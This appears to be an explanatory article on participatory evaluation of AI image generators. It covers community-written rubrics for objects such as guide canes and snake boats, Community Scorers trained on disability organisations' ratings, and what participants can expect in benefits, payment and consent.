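# Participatory evaluation of foundation models: whether community members benefit and what they can reasonably expect in return

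## What is participatory evaluation of a foundation model?

Participatory evaluation is a way of testing an AI model in which people affected by the model help decide what the test measures, how it works or what follows from its results. Participants usually belong to a community with a stake in the model's outputs, such as blind people in Britain, whose canes and braille devices an image generator may draw badly. The practitioners who organise the work are researchers or company employees. Some hold a single workshop, while others work with a community organisation for months.

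### Foundation models and how developers test them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model that, given only a description in words, could make a passable attempt at many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. The chatbots and image generators now in common use are foundation models.

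That generality makes participation harder because a foundation model has no known task or set of users. The designers of an older machine-learning system, such as one that matches food donations to charities, know both and can work out whom to invite. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) adds that because training is expensive, large technology companies control most of these models, and these companies are not accountable to any particular community. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides what to release. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can use, as opposed to a research prototype.

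Evaluating a model means gathering information about its capabilities, behaviour and effects on people to decide whether to use it, where to deploy it or whether to redesign it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this definition. Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of test inputs with a standard way of scoring the outputs. They can easily rerun a benchmark on every new version of a model and use it to compare different models.

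### What the standard tests miss

A model can do well on such tests and still depict a group of people badly. The resulting damage is usually called representational harm. Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, credit the idea to Barocas and colleagues, who contrasted it with allocational harm, in which a group unfairly loses access to jobs, loans or housing. In representational harm, a system's outputs affect what people think about a group, and through that the group's standing in society. One of the paper's examples is a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

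*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses a list of five types of harm: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, imposing identity labels on people without their consent, and presenting the link between a group and certain visible traits as natural. Erasure includes failing to recognise objects that are part of a group's life. An image generator that turns every guide cane into an ordinary walking stick does something very similar. On stereotyping, *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which disabled people reviewed generated pictures of disability. The pictures often showed wheelchair users and made them look sad or lonely, and the equipment was sometimes easier to see than the person.

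Most automatic image scores reward a picture for matching its prompt, looking realistic or being attractive, so a polished photograph of a man with the wrong kind of cane could pass on all of these. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by a team from Microsoft Research, Canva Research and two American universities, compared standard scores with community ratings. Representatives of three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, rated generated images of their communities. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its text, had a tau of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13 for the three communities. CAIRE, which was designed to judge cultural relevance, did little better, at 0.17, 0.08 and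 0.09.

The same team trained a scorer for each community on that community's own ratings and reached agreement of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. This is an improvement, but 0.22 is still weak, and the lead over the best ready-made scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each community's ratings also came from one designated person. There is therefore much stronger evidence that standard scores fail these communities than that anyone has yet built a good replacement.

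According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), users have little influence over what evaluators ask, what counts as success or how findings get back to the community in most evaluations that draw on real conversations with chatbots. Work on images has a similar gap. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and classed only two as community-based evaluation.

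### From a vague idea to a score

"Depicts our culture appropriately" is not something a computer can count. Social scientists have the same difficulty with democracy or ideology, and Wallach and colleagues borrow their solution, a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It divides measurement into steps:

1. **Systematisation** turns a vague idea into an explicit definition.
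2. **Operationalisation** turns the definition into a measurement instrument, meaning whatever produces the scores.
3. **Application** uses the instrument on actual outputs to obtain measurements.

At each stage, someone should also check validity, that is, whether the definition, the instrument and the scores capture the intended idea.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK to define an appropriate picture of a guide cane, a mobility aid that a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. This definition, the systematised concept, is a list of criteria. The cane must be a long stick of about five feet, with white sections on its body and a tip at the bottom. It must not be deformed or have a crooked handle. These criteria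 follow from the requirement that a blind person could use the cane. Two further criteria rule out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes, because participants did not want their cane confused with objects that mainly sighted people use.

To operationalise the criteria, somebody has to decide who or what will look at each picture and answer yes or no to each criterion. This could be a person or an automated judge, which is an AI model that scores another model's outputs. The instrument also needs a rule for combining the answers. Here, a picture scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Applying the instrument means generating a batch of images from a prompt such as "a photo of a guide cane" and scoring them. The choice of batch matters because a good score on that bare prompt is weak evidence about how the model would draw a commuter with a cane on a crowded platform.

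Participants can enter at any of these points. Systematisation is the most open to them, because someone who knows canes can argue about what a proper one looks like without knowing anything about software. When practitioners skip this step, as machine-learning researchers often do, they still make the same choices, but in code or scoring instructions where few outsiders will find them. Participants can also start from an existing definition. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) gave 23 people a definition of erasure to test and criticise.

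During operationalisation, community members can score outputs or object that the scoring instructions leave out part of the definition. Crowdworkers are the usual alternative and probably the cheapest, as Wallach and colleagues note, though they may need more training. During application, participants can question whether the prompts resemble anything they would really ask for. But Johnson and colleagues observe that evaluators typically bring people in only at the end, to rate the model's outputs.

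The framework ends with a set of measurements. How a developer uses them is a separate decision, and a person could take part in all three steps without having any say in that decision.

### Consultation, collaboration and ownership

People can take part in a decision without having power over it. The standard source on this distinction is *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She ranked the kinds of participation she had seen there and in similar programmes on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the outcome.

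| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power |

Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping control of the decision. Arnstein accepted that it could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but called it a "window-dressing ritual" when officials went no further. She quoted a woman who was tired of surveys because nothing ever came of them, except that the surveyor earned three dollars an hour and her own washing didn't get done. Arnstein also acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

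AI researchers have adapted the scheme. Suresh and colleagues use a version from Delgado and colleagues with four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. In the cane example, consultation means that blind participants explain what is wrong with some pictures and the researchers write the criteria. Inclusion would let participants deliberate over particular choices, such as whether red reflective tape is acceptable, which the British participants disagreed about. In a collaboration, they and the researchers would draft the criteria together. Under ownership, an organisation of blind people would decide whether the project should exist and control who may use the result.

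Johnson and colleagues describe their own workshops as consultation, and Nguyen and colleagues find that engagement in AI often stays at that level. Critics call it participation-washing when a project gains credibility from people's involvement but gives them no real influence. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a Māori language project in New Zealand with fuller participation. Its members recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused to hand the recordings to outside companies. They insisted that any technology made from the data should primarily benefit Māori people, and that Māori people should build it.

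### Testing a model and training it

The Māori recordings were meant for building tools, which differs in principle from evaluation. Training data changes a model, while evaluation assesses it without changing it. If someone marks a hundred cane pictures as wrong, the model doesn't improve until a person with access to it acts on those marks.

Many projects do both, however. Masakhane, a volunteer network of more than 400 people working on translation for African languages, gathered language data and also produced 46 benchmarks, as Birhane and colleagues report. Developers also combine the two when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and their choices train a second model, which then rewards the first for producing what people preferred. The people comparing outputs may feel that they are doing an evaluation. Suresh and colleagues class this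 work as consultation, since the development team sets the goals and the rater controls only the ranking.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* builds scorers to measure images, and proposes that developers could also use them to filter training data, reward a model during training, or keep poor images from reaching users. Of these additional uses, the paper tests only filtering, in a simulation. Even so, participants who agree to rate images for an evaluation may also be supplying data for a product.

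### Two reasons for participation, and a doubt

Practitioners give two main reasons for participatory evaluation. The first is that participation makes measures more valid. People who use an object know things about it that a photograph does not show and that an AI model may get wrong. When Johnson and colleagues had a language model write criteria for a braille notetaker, the criteria included a visual display, which is no use to a blind owner. Participants also contribute preferences, which factual knowledge cannot replace. Braille notetakers come with either a braille or a standard keyboard, and the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille one. Qadri, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for 'Thick Evaluations' of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue on similar grounds for constructing measures with communities. However, Kiden and colleagues cite research that found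 human judgements of culture often unreliable and hard to repeat, so a measure may fit a community better and still give different results when repeated.

The second reason is that participation will make models better for the community. Measurement exposes failures, which the developer can then fix. Johnson, Hamna and colleagues, in *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities*, call effective measurement a critical first step towards addressing such errors. Some researchers also hold that including people is right in itself, but unlike the hope of a better model, that argument gives participants no particular benefit to expect.

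Johnson and colleagues, who ran the cane workshops, warn in the ethics statement of their 2026 paper that "participatory evaluation may not yield immediate or tangible benefits for community members". They give improved representation in deployed models as an example of such a benefit. They urge practitioners to be open about how they will use the products of participation, including the measurement instruments, and about what benefits, if any, participants can reasonably expect beyond contributing to research.

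The first reason holds despite the warning, because a set of criteria for guide canes can be more valid than the alternatives even if no developer ever uses it. The warning applies much more to the second reason, which depends on decisions that participants don't get to make and researchers usually don't either.

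## How does a community's knowledge become a test of a model?

In 2026 two research teams used community members' knowledge to score AI-generated images. Johnson and colleagues turned workshop discussions about six objects into written yes/no criteria. The other team asked three disability organisations to collect photographs and rate images, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. People can read written criteria and argue with them. Ratings may capture things that nobody managed to put into words, but they don't show the reasons behind a score.

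### Six objects and 27 people

Johnson and colleagues worked with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two neighbouring states in South India. They chose these communities because members of the research team belonged to them. Those team members also guided the choice of objects, so participants joined after the researchers had settled what to measure:

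- **UK:** the guide cane, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- **Tamil Nadu:** the Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds in rows of pits, and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum.
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a woven gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat also known as a snake boat.

The workshops took place online between December 2024 and April 2025. The paper describes them as an hour long, though the British sessions ran from 45 to 90 minutes and the Indian ones for two hours. British participants received £75, while Indian participants received a 500-rupee Amazon voucher, then worth less than £5. The paper attributes the difference in pay to location, but the gap is much wider than the difference in living costs.

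Each British session involved one blind or low-vision person and a partner of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative. The facilitator read out a description of each image, and the partner could add what they saw. A blind member of the research team had written a template for the descriptions, so that every cane description covered shape, material and colour. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five, one group for each object, so the criteria for the snake boat come from four people.

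Participants looked at a mix of AI-generated images and real photographs. The facilitator asked the British participants to imagine a media company that supplies pictures for slide presentations, and to say which images of canes it could show to users, which it should never show, and why. The Indian participants judged images for a tourism advertisement and had a third option, "needs improvement". Participants then listed the features that mattered most in a good picture of the object.

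For the Indian workshops, the researchers first prompted Stable Diffusion 3, one of their two image generators, with "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", and it produced pictures of food and buildings. They switched to long English descriptions of each object, which worked better, so the participants judged better pictures than someone would have got by typing the object's name into the same model.

### From remarks to a rubric

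After the workshops, the researchers sorted people's remarks into visible features and the reasons for wanting them. Participants in all three communities wanted features that made the object look as if it would work and that distinguished it from better-known similar objects. Blind participants imagined holding the cane in the picture. Participants from Tamil Nadu pointed out that players use the leather straps along a Mridangam's body to tune it. Explaining what distinguishes a Kasavu saree, one participant said, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

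The researchers then wrote a rubric of five to ten yes/no criteria for each object. The guide cane has seven, and an image must meet all of them to count as culturally appropriate. One workshop picture showed a white metal cane with a straight black grip, a rubber tip and two bands of red tape, which appears to meet every criterion. Another showed a white cane with a straight body and a red tip, but it fails because its handle curves downwards. It scores 0, the same as a brown wooden cane with a curved grip that fails several criteria.

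The red tape does not affect the score because participants disagreed about it. The researchers learned in the workshops that a red band in Britain often means the cane's owner is both deaf and blind. They left the tape out of the rubric, along with every other strongly contested criterion and the features that participants consistently called less essential. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only what people agree on can reproduce the dominant view within a community.

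A preference could also be left out of the rubric without anyone disagreeing with it. Blind participants wanted pictures of notetakers to show braille keyboards, partly because this fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. The final rubric accepts either kind of keyboard, since a notetaker can have either, so how the participants wanted the public to see the device doesn't affect the score.

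Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop images, from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for the Pallanguzhi board. To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them by hand to these images, and the results matched the majority view on more than 80% of them. But participants' judgements of the same images had shaped the rubrics, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The rubric's agreement with participants also means less where participants rejected almost everything. They accepted only two of the 16 drum pictures, and the rubric rejected all 16, so it agreed with them on 88% even though it missed both accepted pictures. The saree is a fairer test because participants accepted half of its pictures. The rubric matched the majority on 81% of the saree pictures.

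### Could an AI model have written the rubrics?

Workshops take time, and a developer with users worldwide would have thousands of communities to consult. Asking a language model for the criteria would be far cheaper. Johnson and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and compared its rubrics with their own.

The saree rubrics overlapped a good deal, although GPT-4o's allowed silk and the participants insisted on cotton. GPT-4o's rubric for the notetaker was the worst. Besides calling for a visual display, it described braille only as rows of raised dots, but readable braille comes in cells two dots wide and three or four dots high, as the community rubric specifies. GPT-4o's drum rubric left out the black circular patch on each head, which gives the instrument its tone, and its guide cane rubric required the contested red band.

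In this small comparison, GPT-4o wrote one rubric for each object, and the paper's first author assessed the rubrics with colleagues from the communities. A newer model might well avoid the factual mistakes, but the community's preferences would still be a reason to ask its members.

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested AI-written definitions of two other concepts, hateful rhetoric and digital empathy. Only two experts, one for each concept and both co-authors, scored them from 1 to 5 against versions the team had reconstructed from published research. The AI versions generally scored higher on how finely they divided the concept and how easily someone could turn them into a measure. Their main weakness was inconsistency. For example, one definition of a "target group" did not match the list of groups underneath it. Agarwal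 and colleagues recommend such drafts as a starting point for people to refine, and say that the simulated expert panel in one of their systems cannot replace real experts or affected communities.

Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that community members could first review an AI-written rubric, and practitioners could hold full workshops where it is badly wrong. That would have saved some effort on the saree. It might also have led to less discussion of what people wanted and why, since participants mostly raised this while talking through the pictures.

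### Scoring 300 new images

Once the rubrics were finished, the researchers generated 50 new images of each object, ten from each of five image generators. The team member who had run the relevant workshops scored every image by hand. GPT-4o then scored the same images using the same rubric.

| Object | Passed by the human scorer | Passed by the automated judge | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
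| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% |

No picture of the snake boat met all the criteria. Results varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five, drew acceptable canes 90% of the time and acceptable Pallanguzhi boards 80% of the time, while Flux.1 Dev produced no acceptable pictures. All five generators date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what people get at the end of 2026.

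The reasons the models failed would probably be more useful to a developer than the pass rates. GPT Image-1 mostly failed on the drum because it added decorative patterns to the body, whereas the other models usually left out the black patch. A developer could act on either finding much more easily than on a single score for "cultural quality".

The automated judge, GPT-4o, is weaker than its agreement figures suggest, because most of the pictures were bad. A judge that rejected every picture would have matched the human scorer on 92% of the notetaker pictures and all of the snake boat pictures. For five of the six objects, it would have done at least as well as GPT-4o. The exception is the guide cane, where enough pictures passed that a judge needed some ability to tell good ones from bad.

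The judge's accuracy varied widely by criterion. GPT-4o, which served as the judge, agreed with the human scorer 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid. The human scorer accepted the braille in 10% of the notetaker pictures and GPT-4o accepted it in 66%, so most of the braille GPT-4o accepted was not valid. Agreement was also low on the shape of the snake boat's stern (43%) and the material of the drumheads (46%). For about one criterion in ten, agreement was below 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the criteria with low agreement covered features that participants had called highly important.

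Human scorers also had trouble applying the rubrics. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, agreed with the first on only 64% of the guide canes, having read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections. On the saree, the two disagreed about what counted as "heavy" embellishment. The workshop facilitator remembered that participants liked a patterned gold border and objected only to decoration elsewhere. The rubric left out this part of the community's knowledge, so neither a second scorer nor a machine could use it.

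Clearer wording would fix some of this, and the paper proposes further rounds of revision. The study did not aim for the best possible performance from GPT-4o. But participants attended one-off workshops, so they had no later session in which to correct a misreading of their criteria.

### Starting from photographs

The second project gave community organisations a larger role and more time. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with two Kenyan organisations, one that supports over 3,000 blind and low-vision learners and one of people of short stature with over 600 members, and with an American dwarfism organisation with over 7,500 members. Microsoft had found in an internal review that an image generator was particularly bad at depicting people with these disabilities.

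Each organisation signed a contract that provided financial support in return for taking part in the research, assembling 400 annotated photographs and releasing the finished dataset openly. One person from each organisation led the work three days a week for three months, nearly 40 working days in total, compared with an hour or two for a participant in the cane or drum workshops.

The researchers wanted the leads to describe good representation rather than spend their time on offensive pictures, so they began by asking each lead to pin up ten photographs that represented the community well and explain the choices. One lead chose two girls in school uniform using digital braille devices, with bulky braille books on the shelves behind them. Another chose three footballers of short stature during a match. The leads then picked out their main themes by laying out an imaginary magazine with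 a cover and five feature pages.

They also consulted their members. The lead for the Kenyan blindness organisation held a workshop with 16 people, then visited schools and other educational settings around the country. More than 50 members helped make or review photographs. He had struggled to find suitable pictures online, where the usual image was a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

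The researchers call each collection a Community Library. The standard layout had five themes, each with four sub-themes, and about 20 photographs per sub-theme. The leads wrote down why they had chosen each photograph and drew boxes around up to five important things in it. GPT-4o turned these explanations into prompts for an image generator.

The communities chose the themes, but technical needs determined the layout, because an unbalanced collection could skew any model trained on it. So the researchers had training in mind from the start, as well as measurement. Ray's article on Microsoft's news site, *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, describes the software behind the libraries as a way for communities to "contribute training data for AI systems".

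### Training a scorer on one person's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (November 2026) uses the libraries to test image generators. The researchers ran 100 prompts from each library through three generators, which produced about 300 pictures per community. The project lead rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for how well it represented the community.

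Early trials had shown that more structured tasks did not suit the leads. When asked to choose the better of two bad pictures, they could not consistently say whether it was worse to make a disabled adult look like a child or to erase the disability. They also found it hard to judge representation separately from image quality. A single overall rating avoided both problems.

An overall rating can also differ from a checklist result. The Kenyan blindness lead wanted pictures to show learners with their hands properly placed on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates in a recognisably Kenyan school. The researchers report that he would rate such a picture highly even if the braille device was imperfect. Under the British rubric, a notetaker with invalid braille fails whatever else is in the picture. Both standards are reasonable, but a developer who adopted one of them would be choosing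 whether to prioritise an accurate device or a dignified scene.

The researchers then used each community's ratings to train a Community Scorer, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The model is small by current standards, with 4.6 billion parameters, and training took 2 to 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated the resulting images.

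The test uses Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the scorer and the lead agree on the order of every possible pair of images. Ignoring ties, tau is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs they put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.50 means they agree on 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.22 means they agree on about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

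| Scorer | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, trained on general human preferences | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2, which uses questions and answers to check an image against its prompt | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore, a model that rates how well an image fits its prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the community's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
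| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each Community Scorer beat the untrained version of the same model by a statistically significant margin, so training on the ratings clearly helped. The scorers' leads over LLaVAScore, the strongest general metric, were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, none of them significant after correction. This comparison does not fully support the abstract's claim that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used metrics. With only 90 to 120 test images per community, however, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage.

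The human ratings were also somewhat noisy. The Kenyan blindness lead rated some of the images again six months later, and the weighted kappa between his two sets of ratings was 0.54. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. In several cases he noticed something the second time, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog, and lowered the rating. The scorer trained on his ratings reached a weighted kappa of 0.24 on the test images, so it could still be improved considerably.

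The lead whose ratings trained the scorer also provided all the test ratings. The results therefore show how well the scorer imitates the lead, and they don't reflect disagreement from other members. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that each lead had earned the authority to speak for the community through months of consultation. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), a study of the licences that these organisations wrote for their photographs, reports that two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of power between an advocacy organisation and its members may vary. A second rater from each community would have been a useful check.

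### A simulated filter

A developer could use a scorer without retraining the image generator. The generator would make several images for each prompt, the scorer would rate them, and users would see only those rated above a certain score. The researchers simulated this with their test images, keeping every image that a scorer rated 4 or 5. They then counted how many of the images the lead had rated bad (1 or 2) or good (4 or 5) were kept.

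The untrained model let nearly everything through to the imaginary user, including 95–100% of the bad images. The Community Scorers reduced the share of bad images that got through to 20–50%, depending on the community, but they also blocked 10–31% of the good ones.

The paper's significance tests compare the scorers only with a filter that keeps everything, which is not very hard to beat. A filter based on LLaVAScore would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also removed the most offensive images, including sexualised pictures and people with dwarfism drawn as elves, to protect the leads from seeing them. As a result, nobody has tested how the scorers handle such images. According to the paper, the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harms, so a product would need a separate safeguard.

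Filtering also works only if the generator produces some pictures worth keeping. A developer could discard the bad pictures of the guide cane and still have plenty left. None of the 50 snake boat pictures in the other study met the criteria, so even a perfect filter would have left a user in Kerala with no pictures.

The filtering test was a simulation on a few hundred stored images, and no product used it. Neither the rubric study nor the scorer study describes a developer that has adopted its instrument. A company could start using this work quickly because the rubrics and rating datasets are public, although the organisations control access to their photographs. The facilitator's script for the Indian workshops included a statement to participants that "the insights are used to improve generated visuals". By the end of the study, the participants from Kerala had helped to produce a working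 measure of how badly image generators drew their boats, but they had no control over whether anyone used it to improve the images.

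## What counts as a benefit, and when is it reasonable to expect one?

The participants from Kerala each received a voucher, and they may also get better pictures of snake boats if a developer later uses their rubric. Medical researchers have had to distinguish between these very different kinds of benefit for decades, because they must explain to patients what joining a trial might do for them, and most of the useful terms come from their field.

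### Direct, collateral and aspirational benefit

Nancy King, a lawyer who works on research ethics, complained in *Defining and Describing Benefit Appropriately in Clinical Trials* (2000) that review boards, which approve research on people, argued at length over lists of risks but spent little time on whether anyone could claim a benefit. She sorts benefits into three kinds in her teaching slides, *Risks of Harm & Potential Benefits in Research*. She had medical trials in mind, but the three kinds also apply to AI.

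| Kind | Where the gain comes from | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Receiving the thing under study | The drug relieves a patient's pain | An experimental tool helps a participant during the study |
| Collateral, or "inclusion" | Being in the study, whatever the thing under study does | Free check-ups | New skills or contacts |
| Aspirational | The study's results, which may help society, science or future patients | Later patients get a better drug | Later models draw guide canes properly |

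Most participatory evaluations offer no direct benefit, because participants don't receive anything being tested. In the cane workshops, they looked at pictures and talked about them. Better pictures from a future model would come from the study's results, so they are an aspirational benefit, even for a participant who later enjoys them. Churchill and Nelson (2003), in *Assessing Benefits in Clinical Research*, mention another scheme that separately labels benefits that reach participants only after a trial as "value for research subjects". The label is useful, but these benefits still depend on what happens after the study.

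King also asks researchers to describe the nature, magnitude (including duration) and likelihood of any benefit. "Better representation" is a vague description of a benefit's nature and leaves out its magnitude and likelihood.

### Three harder cases

Suppose that one of the blind participants makes slides with an image generator every day, and that its developer uses the cane rubric to improve it. Her daily use makes her more likely to benefit, and she gains more than almost anyone. The benefit is still aspirational, because she would have had the same improved images if she had declined the invitation and someone else had taken her place. Free access given as thanks for participating would be a collateral benefit, while useful slides she made by trying out an improved generator as part of the study would be a direct one.

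A snake boat rower who never uses an image generator can gain from one only through pictures that other people make, such as a tourist board poster that shows the boat accurately. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, argue that these gains depend on social, political and economic conditions as well as on the model. The rower's more certain gains are collateral, such as an enjoyable discussion of boats with people who know them. King warns that collateral effects can be good or bad, since a chance to talk may help one person and harm another. Participants in AI projects may also have to look at demeaning pictures of their own community.

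An organisation that keeps a dataset is the hardest case. The disability organisations in Kenya and the United States control access to the photographs they collected whether or not Microsoft ever changes a model, so the photographs look like a collateral benefit. Yet they are also a main product of the project, and patients don't usually leave a drug trial in control of its data. King's categories fit this case poorly because she designed them for people who receive treatment. She does observe that what is good for a community may not be good for an individual participant. An organisation could gain influence or income from its collection while the member who posed for a photograph gained nothing.

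### Is payment a benefit?

Payment fits King's definition of a collateral benefit, and Grady lists it as one in *Benefits in research* (2021). But US regulators don't count it when they weigh a study's benefits against its risks. The FDA, which regulates drug trials, classes payment as a "recruitment incentive" in its guidance *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018).

A committee that advises HHS, the US health department, separates three kinds of payment. Reimbursement covers costs such as train fares, so the participant at best breaks even. Compensation is for time and effort, and makes taking part about as attractive as other ways of spending the time. An incentive gives people an extra reason to join. On this view, someone paid a fair hourly rate is no better off than if she had worked that hour elsewhere.

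The main reason for not counting payment as a benefit is that a sponsor could otherwise make a dangerous study look acceptable by paying more. Gelinas, Silverman and Bierer similarly argue in *Benefits that Offset Research Risks and Burdens are Qualitatively Different* (2025) that payment differs fundamentally from the direct benefits that can justify a risk.

In *Is Payment a Benefit?* (2013), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that review boards should count payment as a benefit because they exist to protect participants' interests and autonomy. Boards that ignore payment, he argued, will block some studies that would have been good for participants, researchers and society. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Idealizing Research*, he also complained that no official document gives an argument for the rule against counting payment. According to *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social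 Benefit Requirement* (Hughes, 2020), he challenged the rule by arguing that people accept workers doing dangerous jobs for pay without asking whether the jobs have social value.

US guidance has moved slightly towards Wertheimer. HHS used to tell boards that payment should never be high enough to make people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In 2013 it deleted that sentence and said that participants should be able to weigh "benefits (including remuneration)" for themselves, though boards still should not treat money as offsetting risk. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the change increased the potential for exploitation. *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that underpayment is far more common than overpayment and a greater ethical concern.

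Much of this dispute is about risk, and an hour spent looking at pictures of drums usually involves little. A review board can therefore leave the voucher out when it weighs risks against benefits, without much consequence. The participant can't be expected to ignore it, because it may be her only certain return. Practitioners should tell participants plainly what they will be paid, but they shouldn't present the payment as evidence that the community has benefited, because fair pay covers what they owe for someone's time.

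### The US consent rule

Section 46.116 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to describe to participants "any benefits to the subject or to others that may reasonably be expected". The words "or to others" include aspirational benefits. The rule sets no minimum probability, but it does require researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Someone who gives up an afternoon in the hope that models will produce better pictures of canes would presumably want to know whether any developer has agreed to use the results.

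Under HHS guidance, researchers should state known benefits without exaggeration, present uncertain ones as uncertain, and indicate how much they know about the likelihood. Researchers often don't do this. King calls phrases such as "you may or may not benefit" empty, because they describe neither the benefit nor its likelihood. Churchill and Nelson add that such phrases can suggest a benefit is likely when it isn't. Their team interviewed representatives of US review boards, and 41 of the 42 whose answers they could analyse said their boards looked for benefits to participants, but only nine described a direct benefit in specific terms.

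The facilitator's script for the Indian workshops erred in the other direction, by presenting the use of participants' insights as settled.

The rule also has gaps for AI. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, with some exemptions, and defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). A company that pays for its own workshops and uses the findings only to fix its own product may therefore fall outside the rule.

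Another gap concerns profit. The consent rule requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants if their biological samples may be used commercially and whether they will share in the proceeds. It has no matching provision for the photographs or ratings that people usually contribute to an AI evaluation.

### Mistaking research for help

Patients may also expect more from a trial than it can offer. In 1982 Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz described participants in psychiatric research who assumed that researchers made decisions about their care solely to benefit them. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. In interviews that King reports, 75% of patients in early gene transfer trials expected the procedure to improve their condition, as did 46% of the researchers in charge. Some patients may therefore have picked up their optimism from the researchers.

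The analogy with AI evaluation holds only in part. A blind person in a workshop is not in the researchers' care and is unlikely to confuse a discussion of canes with treatment. A mistaken participant also usually loses only a few hours, whereas a mistaken patient may accept a dangerous drug.

A closer match is the social value misconception, the term Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024) use in *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research* for false beliefs about how much a study will benefit other people. Their main example is Wertheimer, the philosopher who wanted boards to count payment. After a leukaemia diagnosis, he joined a trial, partly to help later patients. The trial closed because too few people enrolled to give meaningful results. He wrote that he might not have joined if the researchers had told him about that risk.

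A participant who helps write a rubric that no developer uses is in much the same position. Earl and colleagues separate the magnitude of a study's benefit from its likelihood. Blind participants can judge better than anyone how much it would matter to have good pictures of canes, but they can't easily judge how likely a company is to act on a rubric, because that depends on budgets and priorities they can't see.

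It is unclear how often people make this mistake. Earl and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence from medicine, and there seems to be no comparable survey of participants in AI evaluations. Dalal and colleagues criticise a "trickle-down" logic among those who run AI projects, who expect improvements in a model to reach the community. If the organisers believe this, participants can hardly be blamed for believing it too.

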